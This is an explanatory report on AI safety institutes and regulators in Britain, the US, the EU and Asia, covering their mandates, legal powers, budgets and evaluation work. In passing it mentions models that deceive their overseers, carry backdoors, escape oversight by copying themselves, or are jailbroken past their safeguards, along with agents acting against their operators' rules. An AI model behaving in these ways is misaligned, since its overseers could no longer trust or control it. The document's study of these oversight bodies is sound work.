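# AI safety institutes and regulators: mandates, evaluations and the division of powers

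## What a safety institute is and what a regulator is

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its government calls it. A regulator is a public body with legal power over the firms in its field. Britain and the United States launched the first two safety institutes in November 2023, and neither government gave its institute legal power over AI companies. The British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As of early December 2026, neither could compel a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to hand over a new model before release.

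### From a taskforce to an institute

AI safety institutes began in Britain. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces them to April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million to focus on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would have an AI Safety Institute. A week later, his technology secretary described the taskforce's "transition" into this more permanent body in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government launched the institute on 2 November, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

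Only part of the taskforce moved to the institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, so different teams handled testing and promotion under the same minister.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the UK government's reasons for creating the institute. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require secret knowledge that only a state holds. The paper also sets limits that still define the institute. It is "not a regulator", is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and does not aim to designate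 any system as safe.

### Frontier models, evaluations and early access

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The governments at Bletchley Park used much the same definition in their joint declaration, which refers to "today's most advanced models" and adds some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. The category is meant to change as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is nowhere near it now. That suits a research body, which can turn to the next model, but it suits a legal rule less well, because a firm has to know whether the rule applies to it. The American government addressed this problem in June 2026 with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that a model becomes a "covered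 frontier model" under the order when it passes a classified test of its hacking abilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency, not the American centre, makes the designation.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. To test capability, an evaluator might give the model a simulated computer network and record how far it breaks in. To test tendencies, the evaluator might watch whether the model deceives the person in charge of it. To test safeguards, specialists try to persuade or trick the model into answering requests it should refuse. In 2023 the British government listed four areas for early work: capabilities that malicious users could exploit, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the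 security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control.

The methods are not yet settled. On 24 November 2026 the American centre was still asking for public comment on draft practices for measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user and one of the central quantities, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American agencies must now use for AI.

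*Pre-deployment access* is access to a model that a developer gives an outside evaluator before release. At that stage the developer can still add safeguards, delay the release, or hold the model back. Once a company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and others have copied them, nobody can reliably recall it. Under the American order, a developer may, but does not have to, give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

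### The first wave

Araujo and colleagues wrote the standard description of these bodies in October 2024. They counted seven jurisdictions with something like a safety institute and singled out three, Britain, the United States and Japan, as a "first wave". Japan had set up its institute in February 2024, and the Bletchley process had strongly shaped all three. The three bodies belonged to government, employed technical specialists, and worked on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy as a whole. They were small and fairly free of bureaucracy, and they had no regulatory powers.

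In the same analysis the first wave has three functions, and evaluation runs through all of them.

- *Research* produces the tests and the knowledge behind them. The British institute, for example, released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and worked on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- *Standards* turn that knowledge into guidance for others. Araujo and colleagues separate developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means turning the text into rules that others act on and that a regulator can often enforce. The first wave mostly did the former.
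- *Cooperation* covers the international summits, the network of institutes that governments agreed on in Seoul in May 2024, and a joint scientific report on AI risks under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Much of this description still holds, and the claim about powers certainly does, at least for Britain and the United States. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons on 18 November 2026, again describes the British institute as "not a regulator". It lists the lack of statutory powers of access, and of any power to halt a release, among ten gaps in the country's framework. The American centre works through voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

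Other parts are now out of date. The British institute has moved from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's page *AI Security Institute*. It is also hard to call it small, because the extra £120 million reported in October 2026 in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* is more than the taskforce's whole initial budget. "Safety-focused" fits the American centre loosely at best, since NIST now describes its purpose as "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial systems and presents it as industry's main point of contact in government. In 2024 only the British institute had published substantial evaluations. The American centre later published its own but then stopped, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped.

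Responsibility for work on standards has also shifted. In 2024 Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. In December 2026, 10 Downing Street announced in a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that the safety institute would itself publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting.

The EU's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but national authorities in the member states enforce most of the EU's rules on AI systems in particular uses. Araujo and colleagues wrote that the Office "regulates the whole AI market" in the Union, which was too broad even at the time.

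### Four powers

What would an institute need in order to count as a regulator? Four legal powers serve as a test.

Making binding rules means writing requirements that a firm must follow, which excludes guidance, however detailed. In October 2026 the American centre and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts against its operator's rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary, so a developer can ignore all ten without breaking a rule.

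A body has the power to compel information or access if a firm cannot lawfully refuse its request. An institute may receive the same documents as a regulator and test the same model, but if the firm can end the arrangement at will, the institute has that access only by agreement.

The power to permit or stop a product may mean that a body must approve the product before anyone sells it, or that it can order the product off the market afterwards. The fourth power, to punish a breach, usually means fines, sometimes through a court.

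A regulator here means a body with any of these powers. Few regulators hold all four in full, because legislatures and ministers tend to keep rule-making for themselves.

| Body | Make binding rules | Compel information or access | Permit or stop a product | Punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute (AISI) | No | No; access by agreement | No | No |
| American centre (CAISSI) | No; voluntary guidelines only | No; access by agreement | No | No |
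| EU AI Office | In part; it steers codes of practice under an act of the EU legislature | Yes | No approval before release; the Commission can require restriction or withdrawal | Yes; the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Data protection authority (EU member state) | Mostly no; it applies legislation and issues guidance | Yes | No general licence; it can ban a use of personal data | Yes; fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
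| Medicines regulator | Varies; the American FDA issues regulations, the British MHRA mainly applies rules that ministers make | Yes, including trial data and inspections | Yes; no general sale without authorisation | Yes, often through the courts |

The data protection row shows that a regulator can act without writing rules of its own. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. The authority applied a general law on personal data, and had neither written a rule about chatbots nor approved or refused the product.

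Medicines regulation differs most from the work of a safety institute. A drug company may not sell a product until it has shown the regulator convincing evidence, so unresolved doubt keeps the product off the market. A frontier developer in Britain or the United States, by contrast, may release a model while the institute is still testing it, or without showing it to the institute at all. The American government has deliberately preserved this freedom. Under a clause in the June 2026 executive order, quoted in Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

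The AI Office both evaluates models and enforces law. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, noted in 2024 that the Office was the only member of the international network with regulatory powers, and concluded that it was not really a safety institute (Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*). But "institute" describes a body's work and "regulator" describes its legal powers over others, so a legislature can make one body both. The Commons committee would separate the roles. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, it wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the existing institute to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce those decisions, with powers to require independent checks and to delay or prohibit deployment.

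### Two ways to crash a car

Car safety offers a cleaner case, because two well-known bodies run very similar tests with very different legal positions.

Euro NCAP is a European programme, backed by several governments and motoring organisations, that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. It cannot approve a car, ban one or fine a manufacturer, but its ratings have had a large effect. The Rover 100 received one star in the first round of results, in 1997. Its sales fell, and Rover dropped it within about a year. Manufacturers began designing cars to do well in the test. However, the Fiat Panda stayed on sale after scoring zero stars in 2018 because it met the legal minimum, which Euro NCAP had no power to change.

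The American road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also crashes cars and publishes the results. Unlike Euro NCAP, it can set binding standards for manufacturers, order recalls and seek fines. An Associated Press story of November 2026, which América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, contrasted AI with road safety, where NHTSA's researchers analyse crash data, share it with the public and set national standards for vehicles. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, since American manufacturers certify their own, but it comfortably passes the four-power test.

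Crash tests use much the same dummies and walls on both sides of the Atlantic, so the quality of a test does not show what authority the tester has. The British institute and the American centre resemble Euro NCAP in their authority, but their position is weaker. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer, whereas no one can buy a model that its developer has not released. Euro NCAP gives star ratings that any buyer can read, while the British institute set out from the beginning not to certify anything as safe. Every car Euro NCAP tests must also meet legal requirements, but neither Britain nor the United States requires a frontier model to pass a safety test by a public body before release. Occasional failures in voluntary testing are therefore more serious for AI models than for cars, because there is no such legal minimum to fall back on.

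### Influence without legal power

A body that cannot give orders may still change what companies and governments do, most directly by advising developers. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024, NIST announced that it planned to work with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Planned feedback is weaker evidence of influence than a changed model, but companies have continued to sign agreements though they have no duty to. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in 2026.

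AI companies may work with safety institutes partly because the institutes do good work. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it was the best at the job, though the think tank describes this evidence as anecdotal. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies also cooperate because refusing a government body risks stricter rules later. If they are right, part of an institute's influence comes from powers that the state has not yet used, and that influence would shrink if companies came to believe that the state would never use them.

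Guidance can influence other countries without being binding. NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, which predates the American centre, is voluntary, but Japan still aligned its own guidelines for business with it.

Ministers also listen to institutes. In the December 2026 statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on conversations with the British institute and the heads of AI companies when he warned that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. He had asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. A fine from a regulator would not have had that effect. Yet in the same statement he could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's evaluations.

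All of this influence fails if a company is determined to refuse. The Commons committee named three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. The last is the hardest case, because it arises only after the institute has done its work well and found something the company disputes.

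Writers on AI policy often obscure this difference by using "oversight" for both kinds of body. The Straits Times described the British institute as one that tests the most powerful models before their release, which is true of many models but could easily be mistaken for a legal requirement. Crowell & Moring called the American scheme a "voluntary regulatory regime", which is nearly a contradiction under the four-power test. Burnham's proposals for international agreement include the principle that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks. Either a visit by invitation or an inspection that the developer has no right to refuse would satisfy that principle.

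## The mandates of the British and American institutes

No statute establishes the British institute or the American centre or sets out their duties, so neither can cite a statutory right to a firm's records, as a regulator can. Ministers and presidents set their mandates and have changed them often. Between February 2025 and December 2026, they renamed the British body once and the American one twice, moved the British body to a new department and gave both new work.

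### How Britain created its institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the British institute by announcement, without a bill. A British department can set up a team, hire specialists and pay for research from the overall budget that Parliament grants it. It can also test any model whose owner agrees. It needs an act of Parliament to impose a duty on others, such as requiring a company to hand over a model. The institute's founding paper of 2023 proposed no such duty, so work could begin at once with the taskforce's researchers.

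Setting up the institute this way was fast, but it left the institute legally part of its department. Its staff work for that department, a minister answers for it in Parliament, and its remit is the one the government most recently announced.

### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office and study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would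 also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The department also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In 2023, the government had included bias on its list of early work. A test for bias might check whether a model ranks the same job application lower when the applicant's name suggests a different ethnic origin. Such harm arises in ordinary uses of AI, and British law leaves it largely to the bodies that enforce equality and data protection law.

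It is harder to establish how much work the institute stopped. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", which suggests that it either dropped no subject or had done little work on the one it dropped. Research on manipulation continued. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, lists the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main concerns, alongside cyber threats and chemical and biological weapons. It also mentions a 2025 institute study which found that chatbots can swing people's political opinions. The government seems to have ruled out judgements about what a model should be free to say, while still allowing research on how its output affects people.

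### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech later that month, which set out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim in softer terms and did not name a bill. In November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

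Binding agreements would have given the institute a legal claim on the companies. Arm's-length status would have put some distance between the institute and its ministers, and if Parliament had written the institute's duties into the act, a later minister could not have changed them in a speech. Kyle himself changed the remit in a speech three months after making the promise.

Mondaq's legal commentary of September 2026, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, notes that the AI bill expected under Prime Minister Keir Starmer had not appeared and that there was no movement under his successor, Andy Burnham. Members of the House of Lords had voiced frustration. Parliament had passed a data bill after a long dispute between its two houses over AI and copyright, but that bill did not regulate AI as such.

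Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a very different bill, the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, whereas Kyle had promised a legal basis for testing. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, circumvent or disable the relevant human authorities. The state would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one had no government backing.

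### The institute's parent department

Sources disagree about which part of government the institute now belongs to, partly because many predate July 2026 and partly because the government has used two names. When Burnham became prime minister that month, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since its launch, and shared out the department's functions. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reports that the leader of the House of Lords announced the reorganisation on Burnham's behalf in a written statement on 21 July.

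The government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published the next day, placed the institute in the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Two days later, the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* listed it under the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two statements are compatible because the new office includes the core functions of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet, as well as the prime minister's staff at 10 Downing Street and a regional growth unit called No. 10 North. The institute's parent department is therefore the Cabinet Office, as the government's page on the institute also says, and within it the institute belongs to the prime minister's new office.

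It sits there alongside a new AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce despite the shared name. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new taskforce, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends cabinet. Burnham asked it to use AI to transform public services and raise growth. As in 2023, the government keeps AI testing and AI promotion close together, but both are now much nearer to the prime minister.

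The Institute for Government, a think tank, had recommended a joint office for the prime minister and cabinet in 2024. It was less pleased to see the science department go, since it regarded that department's creation as a rare reorganisation with a clear logic. This view is somewhat relevant to Britain's AI institute, which moved from a parent department that specialised in science and technology to one that has to coordinate the whole of government.

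Burnham has continued to add to the institute's work from the new office. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street said he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries to help them with the safety of frontier models.

### Adding up the British budget

Published figures for the institute's funding range from £66 million to £360 million. They mostly cover different periods, and the table gives the most likely interpretation of each.

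| Figure | What it most likely covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | The taskforce's starting budget in 2023 | UK government |
| £240 million | Funding granted in 2025 for several years | Mint |
| About £66 million | One year's budget | Mint |
| £360 million | All government backing up to May 2026 | The Indian Express |
| £120 million | Additional money announced in October 2026 | The Straits Times |

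Mint, in a Bloomberg column of September 2026, gives both the £240 million and the annual £66 million. At that annual rate, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, about what one would expect from a grant meant to cover several budget years. Subtracting it from the £360 million in The Indian Express leaves £120 million for everything before the grant. The taskforce's original £100 million would explain most of that, but £20 million remains unexplained. The £240 million, £66 million and £360 million figures all come from journalists, not from published accounts.

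The New York Times printed the £360 million figure five months before The Straits Times reported the new £120 million on 24 October 2026. The earlier figure therefore cannot include the new money, even though the £240 million and the new £120 million also add up to £360 million. If all of the new money is additional, total backing since 2023 is roughly £480 million. How much the new money raises the annual budget depends on how many years it has to last.

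Staff numbers differ less. The Indian Express counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, and Mint more than 100 technical staff in September. The staff come from universities, the intelligence agencies and technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Below the senior leaders, pay is capped at £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for the field. Some recruits turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Even if 100 people earned the maximum, their salaries would take less than a quarter of the annual £66 million. The rest presumably goes on computing power, contractors, research grants and office costs.

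### How the American centre outlived its founding order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order gave NIST several tasks on guidelines and testing, and in November the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do that work.

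Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A few days later he told his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under it, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduces with its notes to the US Code. The institute's prospects looked poor. Citing Reuters, Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that nobody from the institute attended the Paris AI summit in February, although Vice President JD Vance led an American delegation there.

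The institute survived because its legal basis did not come only from Biden's order. The order had given tasks to NIST without founding an institute by name, so revoking it withdrew those instructions but did not abolish the unit. NIST also has its own authority from Congress, which in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 told it to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A NIST team that tests models and writes voluntary guidance falls well within that law, whatever the president's policy. No act required NIST to keep such a team, though, so the administration could have closed the institute, but it chose to rename it instead.

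### The tasks of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that governments had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd as a description of NIST's work, since its AI guidelines had been voluntary all along. As a statement of purpose it was clear enough. Investing News Network reports these tasks for the centre:

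- work with NIST's laboratories to help industry develop voluntary standards for the security of AI systems, particularly against cyber, biological and chemical misuse;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators;
- lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and foreign AI systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and look for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in them;
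- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

The administration also wanted the centre to help guard against what it saw as excessive regulation of AI by foreign governments. The British institute has no comparable role. In other respects the two remits had moved closer together, because within four months both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names and made national security central to their work.

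The word "unclassified" limits the centre more than it may seem to, because some weapons tests require secret knowledge held by the US defence and energy departments and intelligence agencies. The June 2026 executive order keeps this division by leaving its classified decisions to the National Security Agency.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had dropped "safety" from the name of its wider AI consortium, a year after the centre made the same change. The consortium had brought some 280 organisations together to advise on measurement, though NIST had published almost nothing about its meetings or results. One of the restructured consortium's six groups will work on bias and the limitations of generative tools. NIST therefore retains work on bias, which the British government removed from its institute's remit,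 but in an advisory consortium rather than in the centre itself.

### A second new name and $10 million a year

The official term "super intelligence" comes from Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation then changed its name again that autumn, to CAISSI.

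According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order uses "superintelligence" for the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, and Trump gave officials 60 days to work on a possible new definition. Researchers use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the centre's new name does not imply that it has stopped testing ordinary commercial models.

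The order applies only to what the executive controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes it as requiring agencies to comply "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and in "non-statutory documents". If Congress had set the centre's name in law, NIST could hardly have changed it on the president's instruction.

The American centre's funding has changed little despite its new name. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* of 8 November 2026. Associated Press repeated the comparison three weeks later in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), published by WSOC-TV. The ratio is consistent with the £66 million budget reported in the British press, which is a little under $90 million at the exchange rate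 The New York Times used in May. Associated Press also describes the centre as tiny and reports that staff have left and that it has no permanent director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

The American centre's $10 million has to cover evaluations of American and foreign models, standards work and coordination with half a dozen other agencies. The centre can also draw on NIST's laboratories and on colleagues in the security agencies, so its own budget understates what the federal government could bring to a test. Still, with one-eighth of the British institute's money and a longer list of tasks, it will have to leave some of them undone or do them less thoroughly.

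### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a further body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. This task force of senior officials has the stated purpose of coordinating the federal government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

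*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October. The Force has 120 days to give the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or 12 February if they run from the charter's adoption. According to TechRadar, the Force's work could continue after the deadline or pass to another body.

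At its first meeting, also on 15 October, the Force chose cybersecurity, biosecurity and what the White House called "model control and accountability" as its three priorities. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the Force would commission a study from the president's council of science advisers. It would also develop procedures for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection among the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies.

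Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Force cannot punish a company that fails to report, unless one of its member agencies can do so under a law it already enforces. The charter's questions, as described by Hindustan Times, include whether companies should have a legal duty to report, but the White House's account of the first meeting records no discussion of new laws or rules. Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. Both regulators can inspect and penalise the firms they supervise, while the Force has no such powers of its own.

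Democratic Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection also applies to the centre, though NIST has permanent laboratories and a basis in statute, unlike the Force, which has a charter and a deadline.

The Force formally leaves technical work to the centre. Its members are cabinet-level officials with a four-month deadline, and they will not run thousands of tests on a new model. Nothing in the published account of its first meeting takes testing, voluntary standards or agreements with developers away from NIST. The two bodies overlap on standards for advanced models and on incident handling, where the Force wants notification procedures and the centre and two security agencies issued voluntary practices in the same month. The centre has lost some control over policy in both fields, because a group that answers directly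 to the president now decides what to recommend. It may lose more, since White House officials have also asked the centre's staff to report to them informally.

Private auditors compete with the centre in a different way. Under the voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September, each company sets up its own team to check its controls and hires an external auditor. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that the companies had agreed to have both in place by the end of 2026, and wanted the independent committee that will oversee this work to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that such arrangements leave government evaluators with an unclear mission. He has a point, because neither the accord nor the Force gives the centre's results a defined place in the decision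 to release a model. A government tester would still have advantages over a hired auditor, such as access to colleagues with classified knowledge and financial independence from the company under test. It is unclear whether the administration wants to use them.

### Attempts to put the centre in statute

Congress has considered giving the American body a basis in law. In 2024 the Senate's commerce committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into statute, and the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar centre at NIST under another name. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

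Both bills would have kept the body's work with companies voluntary. A legislature can therefore make an institute permanent without making it a regulator, much as Kyle's promise of arm's-length status did not depend on his promise of binding agreements. An institute with legal duties but no power over companies would be harder to abolish or redirect, but a developer could still refuse to work with it.

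### What ministers and presidents can change alone

Most of the events described so far required no vote in either legislature. The following table sets out how far that freedom goes.

| Change | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| New name | The government can decide, as in February 2025 | The administration can decide, as in June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
| New or fewer tasks | The government can decide | The administration can decide, within the authority that Congress has given NIST |
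| New parent body | The prime minister can decide, as in July 2026 | The president can give new work to other agencies, but NIST keeps the duties it has by statute |
| More or less money | Ministers can shift money within the totals that Parliament approves | Congress votes NIST's money; the administration's freedom depends on the conditions attached |
| Closure | The government can decide | The administration can close the unit, subject to any conditions on its money; NIST's own AI duties remain |
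| Power to compel companies | Needs an act of Parliament | Needs an act of Congress, unless an existing statute already allows it |

The exception in the last row has a precedent. In his October 2023 order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The requirement was binding, but it ended when Trump revoked the order, which had also set the institute's first tasks. Britain has no close equivalent that would let a prime minister require such reports on his own authority.

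Funding gives each body some practical protection. The British government would have to explain why it was withdrawing the £240 million it has granted over several years, and dismissing staff with contracts and unfinished research would be inconvenient. In the United States, how secure the $10 million is depends on whether Congress has reserved it for the centre or left NIST free to spend it elsewhere.

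The American centre's host is also harder to abolish. Congress created both NIST and the Commerce Department by statute, so a president would need its agreement to abolish either. Burnham abolished the British institute's first host, which had no such protection, within days of taking office.

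## Institutes in other countries and the network between them

South Korea's legislature has written the country's AI safety institute into law, a step that Britain and the United States have only discussed. Japan, Singapore, India, Canada, Australia and France set up theirs by government decision, as Britain did, while China has an association of research institutions instead of a single body. None of the eight organisations can order a developer to hand over a model. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

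| Country | Legal basis | Host | Main tasks | Tests of unreleased models | Formal tie to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Identifies risks; develops evaluation methods, data and tools | None publicly known | Drafts the safety guideline for the science ministry, which enforces the act |
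| Japan | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Coordinates ministries; publishes guides and test software | None publicly known | None; ministries sit on its council |
| Singapore | Government designation, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing, especially of whole AI systems | None publicly known | Works with the regulator for telecoms and media |
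| India | Government programme, January 2025 | Hub under the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | Research and tools suited to Indian languages and data | None publicly known | None; the government leaves uses of AI to sector regulators |
| Canada | Government decision, November 2024 | Industry department, with some research run through existing research bodies | Research on risks and evaluation | None publicly known | None |
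| Australia | Government decision, November 2025 | Unit in the industry department | Testing, monitoring and advice | None publicly known | Supports existing regulators, without powers of its own |
| France | Government decision, January 2025 | None of its own; a grouping of existing agencies | Evaluation research and national security analysis | None publicly known | Indirect, through a member that works for regulators |
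| China | Association launched in February 2025 | None of its own; universities, laboratories and state think tanks | Research and international dialogue | None publicly known | None publicly known |

Most of these bodies have too little money to copy the British institute, even if developers invited them to. Canada has given its institute C$50 million for five years, Australia A$29.9 million for four, and Singapore about S$10 million a year. Each of the three has less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. The French body, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators with limited resources, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. INESIA advises them to settle first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

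### What a statute adds in South Korea

The Korean institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the law that names it. The science ministry opened it on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with 24 companies, universities and research bodies as partners, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. The act took full effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, says the law established the institute. Because the institute already existed, Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* is more exact in saying that the act called for the minister to establish, designate or operate such a body.

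Article 12 therefore made the institute somewhat more secure. It permits the minister to run a safety institute but does not specify its host. A minister could move the work to another laboratory or let it shrink, but removing the institute from the law would require a vote in the Assembly. In Britain, by contrast, Burnham was able to take the institute into his own office without a vote.

The institute's own description of its work is modest and does not make clear whether the statute let it do anything it could not do before. In *AI Safety Assessment*, Korea AISI describes identifying risks that need management at national level, such as models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. It works with industry and universities to develop evaluation methods for these risks, and builds data sets and tools.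 Korea AISI's *Organization* lists three sections, covering policy and international work, evaluation, and basic research, none of which has inspection or enforcement among its duties.

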